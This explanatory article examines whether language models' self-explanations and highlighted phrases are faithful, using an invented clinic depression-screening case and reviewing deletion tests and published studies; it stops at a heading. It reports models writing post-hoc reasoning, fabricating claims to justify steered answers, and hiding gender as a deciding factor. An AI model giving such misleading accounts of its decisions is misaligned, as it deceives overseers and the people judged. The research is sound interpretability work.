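# Do language models' explanations and highlighted phrases show what drove their predictions?

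## What makes an explanation faithful

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is, given the surrounding text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea from early statistical models to present chatbots. A language model can also classify text, such as a film review as "positive" or "negative", or a patient's note as "high risk" or "low risk". If someone asks why it chose a label, it will write a reason and pick out the phrases that supposedly mattered.

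A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own output. Self-explanations are easy to obtain and usually read well, so people want to use them to check a model's decisions, but for that they need to be faithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what determined the model's output, while plausibility is the degree to which it convinces people or matches the reasons they would give. Readers can easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness because they see only the explanation, not the computation behind the answer.

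### A screening example

Suppose a clinic runs each new intake note through a language model that scores the risk of depression from 0 to 1. The case is invented. One note reads:

> Referred by the university counselling service. Student, 21. Wakes at four most mornings and cannot get back to sleep. Has stopped going to choir, which she used to love. Eating normally. Denies thoughts of self-harm.

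The model returns a score of 0.81, and the clinic follows up any score above 0.5. The model also gives a free-text rationale, which is a self-explanation in ordinary sentences: "The student has disturbed sleep and has given up an activity she used to love. Both are common signs of depression." The screen highlights the phrases "Wakes at four most mornings", "cannot get back to sleep" and "stopped going to choir".

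The clinic might check four things, and each needs different evidence. A clinical interview with the student would settle whether the score is correct. Whether the explanation is plausible depends on its readers. A text search of the note would show whether the quotations are real. Finding out whether the explanation is faithful takes an experiment on the model.

Suppose someone runs that experiment, replacing the opening sentence with "Self-referred", and the score drops to 0.38, perhaps because nearly everyone the counselling service referred in the training data was depressed. The explanation has then left out the sentence that raised the score above the threshold, even though the student may still be depressed, the rationale reads well and all three phrases are in the note.

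Each of the four properties can hold without the other three. Suppose the interview finds no depression, only a noisy flatmate who wakes the student and a laboratory class that clashes with choir. The model's score is then wrong. If the model explained it with "She came via counselling" and highlighted "came via counselling", a clinician would find the reason poor and the highlighted words would not occur in the note, but the explanation would be faithful if the referral drove the score. If the model instead highlighted "Eating normally", the quotation would be accurate, but the score would still be wrong and the explanation would be neither plausible nor faithful. The original rationale stays plausible even if the score is wrong, the referral drove it, and the third highlight is changed to "lost interest in choir", which the note does not contain. Finally, a score can be correct even if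 the model's explanation is that the student is "aged 21", which misquotes the note, persuades nobody and had no effect on the score.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, make the same distinction for real systems. An explanation can be faithful even when the prediction is wrong, and it can be convincing yet miss what drove the prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models explained a decision by producing a counterfactual, a changed version of the input used to test whether the output changes. One style of prompt, which guided the model with rationales, brought the edits closer to the evidence that people would choose but made the edits less faithful.

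Real quotation is the easiest of the four properties to verify, but it reveals the least about what drove a prediction. *EviGen* (2026) checks clinical rationales by matching each quoted phrase against the patient's notes, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. It calls the result "faithfulness", so readers who see that word in a product description should ask which property the supplier measured. Models sometimes fail even this check. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, both now old, to support their labels with quotes. On most datasets the models nearly always returned at least one valid quote, but on long articles comparing medical treatments, GPT-4 returned none in 40% of cases and Gemini 1.5 returned none in 25%.

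Newer models mostly quote accurately, but their quotes may not fully support their claims. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 synthetic clinical questions and required a word-for-word quote from a treatment guideline for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a real quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them, mostly because they supported part of a claim but missed a detail. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 quoted accurately in only 69.0% of its citations. Even a quote that fully supports a claim could have had no influence on why the model made it.

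### Three kinds of highlight

Three different processes could have produced the yellow highlights on the clinic's screen, and the clinician couldn't tell which one did by looking at them.

A generated highlight is text that a model produces when asked to quote the part of the input that supports its answer. Elbakian and Carton describe such explanations as generated alongside the label, and therefore inherently unfaithful if faithfulness requires a built-in tie to the prediction. That is a strict reading, since a generated highlight may happen to be accurate. But the method guarantees only that the model produced the words on request, and the words may not even appear in the input.

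An attribution highlight marks a phrase that received a high importance score from a calculation on the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual form, in which every input token (a word or part of a word) receives a score and the software marks the highest. Some methods compute the scores by deleting words and observing how the output changes, while others use quantities inside the network. The highlighted phrase always occurs in the input, and its score is measured on the model that made the prediction, but the score is still an estimate that depends on the method's assumptions. Sun points out, for instance, that scores for single tokens cannot capture words that matter only in combination.

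The phrases might also come from a system that predicts from those phrases alone. One part receives the whole note and selects some phrases, and another produces the score from only the selection. Elbakian and Carton trace this design, the rationale model, to work by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola in 2016. It supports a much stronger claim than the other two kinds of highlight. If "Referred by the university counselling service" is not in the selection, the predicting part had no access to it. But the selecting part did, and may have picked the gloomier phrases because of it, so the highlights don't show why those phrases were selected.

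Readers may also be unable to tell how a written explanation was produced. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), one kind of explanation starts as attribution scores, which a language model rewrites as fluent prose with the important phrases highlighted. The result would look much like a rationale the classifier wrote for its own prediction.

### Answering first and explaining first

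A language model writes an explanation as it writes any other text, by computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Whatever it writes first therefore affects what it writes next. A model that answers first draws the answer *a* from P(*a* | *x*), the probability of each answer given the note *x*, and then draws the explanation *e* from P(*e* | *x*, *a*). A model that explains first draws *e* from P(*e* | *x*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *x*, *e*).

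In the answer-first order, the score of 0.81 is already in the text when the model starts its rationale. The model is likely to continue with what people usually write after a high depression score, and they write about sleep and lost interest far more than about referral routes. The same two sentences could therefore follow whether the score came from the symptoms or from the counselling service. This is close to a label-conditioned explanation, which a human or model writes after being given the answer to justify. A clinician who receives the label "high risk" and must mark the supporting phrases is in a similar position.

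Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the model has no separate record of how it reached its answer, because the same process generates both the answer and the explanation. That seems a good reason not to assume faithfulness, but a weaker reason to rule it out, since the same network processes the same note both times. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that self-explanations from every model they examined helped other models predict that model's behaviour, which suggests that the explanations carry some information about it.

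When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, that reasoning, called its chain of thought, becomes one of the inputs to the answer and can affect it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has causal faithfulness if the answer depends on the written reasoning, which is possible only when the reasoning comes first. It has explanatory faithfulness if it accurately describes the decision process, which it can do whether it comes before or after the answer. Faithfulness as defined above is the explanatory kind.

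Explaining first does not reliably make answers more accurate. Elbakian and Carton found that order had no significant effect on accuracy for Gemini 1.5. GPT-4 mostly did slightly better when it answered first (83.5% against 78.3% on a set of health claims).

An explanation written before the answer can also be unfaithful, in part because the answer may already be settled when the explanation begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activations of five small models at the last token before the reasoning started. A simple linear test on those activations alone predicted the eventual yes-or-no answer with an AUC above 0.9 on most tasks (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The exception was logical deduction, where the AUC was 0.69 to 0.88 and the written reasoning improved accuracy most. When Cox and colleagues pushed the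 activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched to it and sometimes made false claims to support it, as when one stated that Lionel Messi was a basketball player.

Studies of models trained to reason at length have found similar results. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, interrupted the model Qwen3-4B after each sentence of its reasoning and forced an answer. The answer changed in only 32% of queries. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On exam questions that mostly need recall, the final answer could be read from the activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions the gap was smaller, and it was smaller in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Early answers were rarest on school mathematics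 problems. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that two small models already had the right answer after the first step in under 5% of the problems they went on to solve.

Faithfulness therefore depends on how much the model needs the written steps. None of these experiments used intake notes, but scoring six short sentences for depression is probably closer to the easier tasks. The most similar task in Cox and colleagues' set, judging whether a social interaction is acceptable, gave AUCs above 0.99 before the models had written any reasoning.

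Even a chain of thought that determines the answer can mislead by leaving out something that influenced the reasoning. The counselling referral might make the model more likely to write about sleep and choir and less likely to mention "Eating normally", without the referral appearing in the reasoning. The score might then follow from what the model wrote.

### Unsound and incomplete explanations

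An explanation can fail by including something that did not influence the output, which makes it unsound, or by leaving out something that did, which makes it incomplete.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) defines this precisely. It divides the input into a set of concepts, *C*, and calls the ones that the explanation credits *K*. The explanation is sound if every concept in *K* has a causal effect on the answer, and complete if *K* includes every concept in *C* that has such an effect. In the clinic's note, the concepts are the referral, the student's age, her sleep, choir, her eating and the denial of self-harm, and the rationale credits sleep and choir. Changing the referral moved the score from 0.81 to 0.38, so the rationale is incomplete. If changing the sentence about choir made no difference, the rationale would also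 be unsound.

Luo and colleagues illustrate incompleteness with a hiring question from earlier work by Matton and colleagues. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and across 100 trials it picked the woman 74% of the time. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. It explained its choices by traits and skills, and often by age, but never by gender.

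There is a trade-off between soundness and completeness. A rationale that repeated the whole intake note would omit nothing, but it would be useless because it would credit irrelevant details along with the ones that affected the prediction. A two-sentence rationale has to leave something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that much of what researchers have reported as unfaithful reasoning is this kind of omission and should not count as unfaithfulness. Under the definitions used here, an omission does make an explanation less faithful, but how much it matters depends on what is missing. For a screening service, it matters a lot if the rationale leaves out a referral route that determines who gets a follow-up call.

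### Jacovi and Goldberg's account

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gave much of this vocabulary its present form. It argues that researchers kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness, often without naming either. To illustrate the danger, it describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

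Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness, a rule that many later evaluations break. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The rule also excludes comparison with the phrases that experts would have marked, since experts mark what ought to matter. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with highlighted content words and would do better at their task, though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. In their view, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable"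 also needs to be tested like any other.

How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing methods. They set these out without endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree. The assumption also justifies tests in which a person sees the input and the explanation and tries to reproduce the model's decision. Taken literally, the assumption is doubtful. If every student referred by the counselling service also sleeps badly, a model that relies on the referral and a model that relies on sleep will agree on every note the clinic receives. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that language models can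 give different answers and explanations when run twice on the same input.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on two similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar. If changing the student's age from 21 to 22 leaves the score at 0.81 but moves all the highlights, something is wrong with the highlights. The assumption is hard to apply because it is unclear which inputs count as similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's output, so two notes that look the same to a clinician may not be similar for the model.

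Tests that delete phrases rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Two common measures from such tests are comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted phrases are deleted, and sufficiency, which is how far it falls when only those phrases are kept. But words do not contribute independently. For example, deleting "Denies" from the last sentence of the intake note reverses the meaning of the sentence. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that a language model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the input, and that it sometimes still predicts a sentiment after every word expressing one has been deleted.

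Because these assumptions are so fragile, a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers kept doing so, and they thought it unproductive. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so it will differ from the model's reasoning on some input. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for some models or tasks but not others, or for some kinds of input but not others. For example, the clinic might find that its highlights are faithful enough on notes from patients who referred themselves, but not on notes that mention the counselling service. It could then use the highlights only for the self-referred patients, provided it had tested enough notes of both kinds to know where the highlights are reliable.

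## How deletion tests check highlighted phrases

To find out where its highlights are reliable, the clinic could start by deleting the highlighted phrases and seeing how far the score falls, which is the most common test of faithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this test into two measures that are now standard. ERASER is a collection of seven text datasets, on film reviews, clinical trials and other subjects, in which people have marked the evidence for each answer.

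### The procedure

1. Give the model the full note, and record its score and its highlights.
2. Delete the highlighted phrases, run the model again and record the new score.
3. Return to the full note, delete everything except the highlights, run the model again and record that score.

The instructions to the model should stay the same throughout, and each run should start a fresh conversation so that the model can't see its earlier answer. If p is the probability that the model gives to its original answer, then:

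comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without highlights)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlights alone)

High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both evidence that the highlighted phrases drove the prediction. Comprehensiveness is negative if deleting those phrases makes the model more confident in its prediction.

Some researchers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, subtract the difference from 1, and Sun counts how often the label stays the same. A supplier's "sufficiency of 0.9" could therefore be very good or very bad, depending on which definition the supplier used.

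The source of p also matters. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) describes calculating it from a language model by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that spell out an answer such as "high risk". A risk score that the model writes as text, like the clinic's 0.81, is a different quantity. If the supplier doesn't reveal token probabilities, the clinic can use the written score, averaged over several runs.

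### The test on the intake note

Suppose the clinic runs each version of the invented note twenty times. The full note, which scored 0.81 in a single run, averages 0.82.

| Version of the note | Average score | Fall from 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.82 | |
| Without the highlights | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| Without random phrases of the same lengths | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Highlights alone | 0.80 | 0.02 |
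| Without the referral sentence | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Deleting the highlighted phrases lowered the model's predicted probability by 0.08, which is the comprehensiveness score. Deleting random phrases lowered it by 0.03, so only about 0.05 of the drop seems to come from the content of the highlighted phrases. Either the model made little use of them or something else in the note made up for their absence, and the clinic cannot tell which from these figures.

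The sufficiency of 0.02 shows that the three highlighted phrases are enough for a high score by themselves, but not that they produced the high score on the full note. Keeping only the highlights also removed "Eating normally" and "Denies thoughts of self-harm", which presumably lower the score. When those sentences are present and only the referral is missing, the score is 0.45, even though all three highlights remain.

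Deleting the unhighlighted referral sentence changed the score more than four times as much as deleting all the highlights. The two standard measures could not have revealed this omission, because neither involves deleting an unhighlighted sentence by itself.

### Flip rates and deletion curves

The flip rate is the proportion of notes for which deleting the highlights changes the model's label. The clinic follows up notes that score above 0.5, so deleting the highlights from this note doesn't cause a flip, but deleting the referral does. Flip rates can be calculated without probabilities and have an obvious practical meaning. However, they count a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 but not a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.51.

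*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared six measures by how reliably each scored the output of a real attribution method above random importance scores. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were among the best, and two flip measures were the worst. One flip measure is whether deleting the top-ranked word changes the label, and the other is the fraction of words that must be deleted before the label changes. The measures can also give contradictory rankings. On the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", one attribution method ranked first of four by the fraction of words deleted and last by sufficiency.

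*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the proportion of cases in which a model's own edit to the input changes its prediction. The clinic is instead testing phrases that the model cited.

A deletion curve avoids the need to choose a single number of words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues rank the words by importance, delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and average the drops in the model's confidence. Suppose the drops are 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.30. Their formula also counts the starting point, before any words are deleted, so the average is 0.40 / 6 = 0.067. Chan and colleagues divide by five, which would give 0.08. In both cases, the 50% deletion contributes three quarters of the total.

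Curves suit long documents and attribution highlights. The intake note has only 35 words, so 1% of it is about a third of a word. Generated highlights usually come without a ranking, though the clinic could ask the model to rank its phrases by importance.

### What to compare a fall with

Almost any deletion can lower a score, since it leaves the model with less text and often with broken sentences. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore compare each set of highlights with 50 random sets of the same size. Their win rate is the proportion of random sets that the highlights beat, and chance would give 50%. When they applied the same idea to the reasoning steps of ten newer models, the ordinary comprehensiveness score and the win rate disagreed in 44% of the tests. In 92% of those disagreements, the ordinary score was the favourable one.

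The clinic's figure of 0.79 came from one random selection, which happened to miss the referral. With 50 random selections, many would include part of the referral sentence. Suppose deleting the highlights lowers the score more than 34 of the 50 random deletions do, a win rate of 68%. The other 16 are worth reading because most of them will have removed part of the referral. Reading them is an easy way to find evidence that the highlights left out.

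Another option is to divide by the random result, as *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) does. A value above one then means better than random. The clinic would get 0.08 / 0.03 = 2.7, but the denominator is so small that the ratio would be 4 if the random fall were 0.02 and 2 if it were 0.04.

The clinic also needs the score for an empty note. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment, "makes sense. have a good one", which a model correctly labelled as containing no personal attack. People had highlighted nothing in it, and this empty highlight got a near-perfect sufficiency of 0.971 on their reversed scale, because the model predicts "no attack" for empty text too. Their correction divides by the difference between the full text and no text:

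normalised sufficiency = [p(highlights alone) − p(empty)] / [p(full text) − p(empty)]

normalised comprehensiveness = [p(full text) − p(text without highlights)] / [p(full text) − p(empty)]

If an empty note scores 0.30, the clinic's highlights have a normalised sufficiency of 0.50 / 0.52 = 0.96 and a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.08 / 0.52 = 0.15. The 0.80 for the highlights alone would be almost no evidence of sufficiency if an empty note scored 0.79, because the highlights would have added only 0.01.

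Finally, the score may vary even when nothing has changed, so the clinic ran every version twenty times. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the difference between two averages of twenty has a standard error of about 0.013. The fall of 0.08 is about six times that, so it is very unlikely to be chance, but the fall of 0.02 could easily be. With one run per version, the standard error would be 0.057, and even the fall of 0.08 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

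### Evidence that overlaps or works together

"Wakes at four most mornings" and "cannot get back to sleep" both indicate poor sleep. Deleting either one may leave the score unchanged because the other remains, so a tester who deletes one phrase at a time could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The same test can overstate the combined effect of "stopped going to choir" and "which she used to love". Giving up choir may count as a sign of depression only if she enjoyed it. Deleting either phrase would then remove the whole effect, and adding the two drops in score would count it twice.

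Deleting phrases in groups as well as one at a time shows how they interact. If deleting two phrases together lowers the score by more than the sum of the drops from deleting each alone, they overlap. If the drop is smaller than that sum, they probably depend on each other. Brom exhaustively scored combinations of words and found that single words and pairs were enough for short inputs. The method detected overlapping evidence even when the model's supplier rounded probabilities to two decimal places.

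Suppose the clinic deletes both the highlights and the referral, and the score falls to 0.20. Deleting the highlights then lowers the score by 0.08 when the referral is present, but by 0.25 (from 0.45 to 0.20) when it is absent. So the model responds to the symptoms, but the referral mostly makes up for them when they are missing. The explanation is still incomplete, but a comprehensiveness of 0.08 would be a poor reason to call it unsound.

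Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Keeping or deleting each of the note's six sentences gives 2^6 = 64 versions, which is manageable, but doing the same with its 35 words gives about 34 billion. The tester therefore has to choose which groups of words to delete, and could miss a combination that matters.

### Unnatural text

With the highlighted phrases deleted, the middle of the clinic's note reads "Student, 21. and. Has, which she used to love." The model has probably seen few notes like that, so its score may reflect the broken sentences as well as the missing symptoms.

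Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, don't think this makes the result strictly ambiguous, because deleting the words did cause this particular model's confidence to fall. They object to what readers take the score to mean. People expect importance to reflect what a model has learned about the words, but a model's response to an unfamiliar kind of text depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started training with.

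Researchers tested how much the unfamiliarity of text with missing words affects deletion tests by training classifiers on both ordinary text and copies with most of the words removed. This made the models up to 22.9 percentage points more accurate on text with missing words. It also lowered comprehensiveness, by up to 24 points for one way of choosing highlights, which suggests that unfamiliar text had inflated the original scores.

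Retraining has a drawback for the clinic, however, because the test then concerns a different model from the deployed one. As *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out, the same drawback affects an older design, which deletes the supposedly important words from the whole dataset and trains a new model on what is left. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) compares the new model's accuracy with that of a model trained after random deletions. If the dataset contains overlapping clues, the new model can learn to use the ones that remain, so the method repeats the deletion and retraining to remove those as well.

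Replacing the phrases with natural text leaves the model unchanged. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a text generator to write the replacements, and its results were consistent across different generators but not across cruder ways of swapping words. Deletion and replacement can give opposite results. Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with words from other texts, after blocking any that would reveal the label. In their most extreme case, the same highlights had a win rate of 86% with deletion, clearly better than random, but 43% with replacement, worse than random. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both win rates and treating the gap between them as uncertainty about the result.

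Replacing a phrase can also mislead, because the new words are themselves evidence. Deleting the referral gave 0.45, but replacing it with "Self-referred" gave 0.38, perhaps because the model has learned that self-referred patients are less often depressed. There may be no neutral way to say how a patient arrived, so the clinic should try several replacements.

### Answers from background knowledge

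A model can also infer deleted information from patterns it learned in training. If most students referred by the counselling service sleep badly, the model might still treat this student as a poor sleeper after the sleep phrases are deleted. Random deletion would not reveal this inference.

The empty note gives a partial check. If it scored nearly as high as the full note, the model would be relying on its general expectations, and an explanation that cited any phrase would be doubtful. The clinic can also replace the sleep phrases with "Sleeps well", which contradicts the assumption. If deleting the phrases has no effect but contradicting them lowers the score, the model uses information about sleep but didn't need this note to supply it.

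### How highlights chosen by people score

Carton and colleagues found that phrases people had marked as evidence often did not score well on the measures, though they might be expected to. The study covered six datasets and four types of classifier. With RoBERTa, a language model that was the most accurate of the four, the comprehensiveness of human highlights was only about 0.3 to 0.5. On five of the six datasets, the human highlights were also less sufficient for RoBERTa than for at least one much simpler classifier.

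Annotators sometimes missed evidence. One Wikipedia comment contained two personal attacks, but the annotator marked only one. The marked attack was fully sufficient for the model's prediction, yet deleting it barely changed that prediction (comprehensiveness was 0.001) because the other attack remained in the text. In other cases the annotator was right and the model had failed to learn the task, as when it didn't treat "sits" and "laying" as contradictory.

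To separate such causes, Carton and colleagues removed random portions of the human highlights and watched how the scores changed. If sufficiency falls slowly and comprehensiveness quickly, the highlighted words overlap, because a few of them can support the prediction whether they stay in the highlights or are left in the rest of the text. If both fall slowly, many of the words are irrelevant. Human highlights in the film reviews and the personal-attack data overlapped a lot. In tasks that compare a document with a question or claim, the highlighted words more often depended on each other.

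A low deletion score therefore doesn't show that a clinician chose the wrong phrases. Basu and Chakraborty found essentially no correlation between win rates and overlap with human highlights (an absolute value below 0.04 for each of three models). Conversely, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) extracted passages behind a model's predictions about human rights cases. The passages had strong deletion scores but differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give.

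### Do these tests suit language models?

In an opinion paper without experiments, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that tests based on changing the input are unsuitable for self-explanations. They say such tests rest on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and that language models violate all of them. They cite variation between runs, sensitivity to trivial edits and reliance on background knowledge. They also note that unnatural text may trigger odd behaviour such as refusals.

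The premises are mostly right, but the conclusion seems too strong. Jacovi and Goldberg link deletion tests only to the linearity assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently. A deletion test compares a model with itself, so it doesn't assume that two models with the same predictions reason the same way. Variation between runs is still a practical problem. Averaging over runs handles it, at least for claims about the model's typical behaviour, but can't show what happened in the single run that the clinician saw.

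The test also needs a control for sensitivity to trivial edits. The clinic can remove a comma, change the spacing or write "21-year-old student" for "Student, 21". A fall of 0.08 is meaningful if such edits move the average score by 0.01, but if they move it by 0.10, only the fall of 0.37 for the referral is meaningful.

On background knowledge, Herrewijnen and colleagues grant that an unchanged prediction can be evidence against an explanation. If a model cites a phrase but gives the same answer without it, the explanation may be unfaithful. The deletion test is meant to detect this, provided that group deletion and contradictory replacements have ruled out other reasons for the unchanged answer.

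Their warning about artificial text is harder to address. Replacements written by a language model may contain patterns that the tested model can use to make its prediction, such as text in its own style. Sentences copied from other patients' real notes would reduce that risk, but they might not fit the case and could also make the note unnatural, for example by describing a student as retired. Refusals are easier to handle, because the clinic can count them separately instead of treating them as low scores.

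## What deletion tests have found

In published deletion tests, removing the phrases that a language model cites usually changes its prediction more than removing random text does. The difference ranges from large to barely detectable, depending on the model, the task and how the researchers ran the test.

### Early results

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and give every word an importance score. They compared its scores with those from two standard attribution methods. Occlusion deletes one word at a time and records the change in confidence, while LIME deletes many random groups of words and fits a linear regression to the results. When ChatGPT answered before explaining, its own scores and LIME's both had a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.20 for occlusion. When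 it explained first, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for its own scores, 0.17 for LIME and 0.15 for occlusion. LIME needed about 183 extra queries per sentence, so ChatGPT's own scores looked like a substitute that needed far fewer queries.

But the three methods differed a lot in which words they identified as important, and the test may not have been sensitive enough to separate good lists from bad ones. ChatGPT wrote its confidence as a round number, which often didn't change when words were deleted. It gave 0.90 to "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and still gave 0.80 when only "One of the, movies" remained. In the explain-first version, deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of words.

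Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested explanations without using confidence scores. They asked a model to list the words that, if removed, would make a text impossible to classify. They then replaced those words with "[REDACTED]" and asked for the label again in a new conversation. The model could answer "unknown", and the list passed only if the model could no longer classify the text.

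The results depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation. Llama 2 70B did well on simple synthetic stories, in which only a person and a place matter, and on judging whether one passage implies another. It did badly on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B did far better than every other model. When the models blanked out the important words instead of listing them, Falcon 40B did best on film reviews.

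This test is hard to pass because the list must be complete. If a review calls a film dull in five ways, a list of four of them will probably fail, even if all four influenced the answer. The wording of the request could also cause a failure, although rewording it made little difference for Llama 2 70B.

Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, tested three small models on 200 titles of food recall notices and 200 snippets of film reviews. They masked a fifth of the text at a time, starting with the most important words in one test and the least important in another. They concluded that the phrases the models chose often matched human choices but did not fully reflect the models' decisions.

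### Film reviews and news articles

Brandl and Eberle's *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* compares generated, human and attribution highlights more fully. They used four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models classified sentences from film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and checked claims about climate change against snippets from Wikipedia.

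Brandl and Eberle first measured how closely the models' highlights agreed with people's. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of highlights overlap no more than they would by chance and 1 when they are identical.

| Text | Kappa between model and human highlights |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | mostly 0.4 to 0.6, with lows of 0.31 to 0.33 in Danish and Italian |
| News: excessive overtime | 0.21 to 0.48 |
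| News: physical and sexual violence | 0.27 to 0.41 |
| News: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19 to 0.27 |
| News: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Articles about overtime and violence contain telltale words such as "hours" and "sexual", which probably made agreement easier. Length can't fully explain low agreement, because the climate texts are much shorter than the news articles, averaging about 200 tokens compared with 945. The people who annotated the climate claims agreed only weakly with one another (a kappa of 0.36), so the models had no clear standard to match.

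Kappa measures plausibility, so to test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted tokens a few at a time and tracked the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and the alternative. They did this for the film reviews and news articles but not for the climate claims, because they had no clear way to apply their attribution methods to a collection of separate statements. One method, Gradient×Input, multiplies each token's numerical representation by the output's sensitivity to it. The other, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the output back through the network and divides the credit among the tokens.

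In the study, masking the generated highlights caused the steepest drops, with most of the effect coming from the first 5 to 10% of tokens masked. Human highlights did about as well or somewhat worse. Attribution highlights were generally weaker at finding the first few influential tokens, and Gradient×Input was consistently the weaker of the two attribution methods. On the news articles, the gap sometimes shrank and then partly recovered as more text was masked. Brandl and Eberle suggest that removing an influential phrase can change the meaning of the remaining evidence.

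The attribution methods often gave high scores to structural tokens, such as the marker that opens the text, and to publishers' names and dates. These scores are not necessarily wrong, since a model may need such tokens to process its input, but readers learn little from them about the evidence.

The steepest curve depends on a ranking that Brandl and Eberle added, because the models returned their highlights unranked. They looked for the highlighted tokens whose removal would shrink the gap most, masked those, and repeated the search on the rest. The curve therefore shows that a search can find some influential tokens among the highlights. Masking the same highlights in random order had a much smaller effect.

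A clinician looking at several yellow phrases is closer to the random-order case, since the screen doesn't show which phrase had the most effect. The human highlights went through the same search as the generated ones, so comparing the two is reasonably fair. The attribution highlights kept the order of their own scores, which put them at a disadvantage. A search would also find the most influential tokens in a random set of words, so the best control for the steepest curve would be random words ranked by the same search.

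The models also had to explain only their correct answers. For the news articles, they supplied highlights only when the article contained the sign of forced labour in question. This left out many cases, since the four models' macro-F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.25 to 0.57 on abuse of vulnerability. Madsen and colleagues discarded wrong answers too. Such a test would exclude the note from the clinic's student if she turned out not to be depressed. A screening service particularly needs to understand its false alarms and missed cases, and neither study shows whether highlights are as faithful there.

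### Clinical-trial protocols

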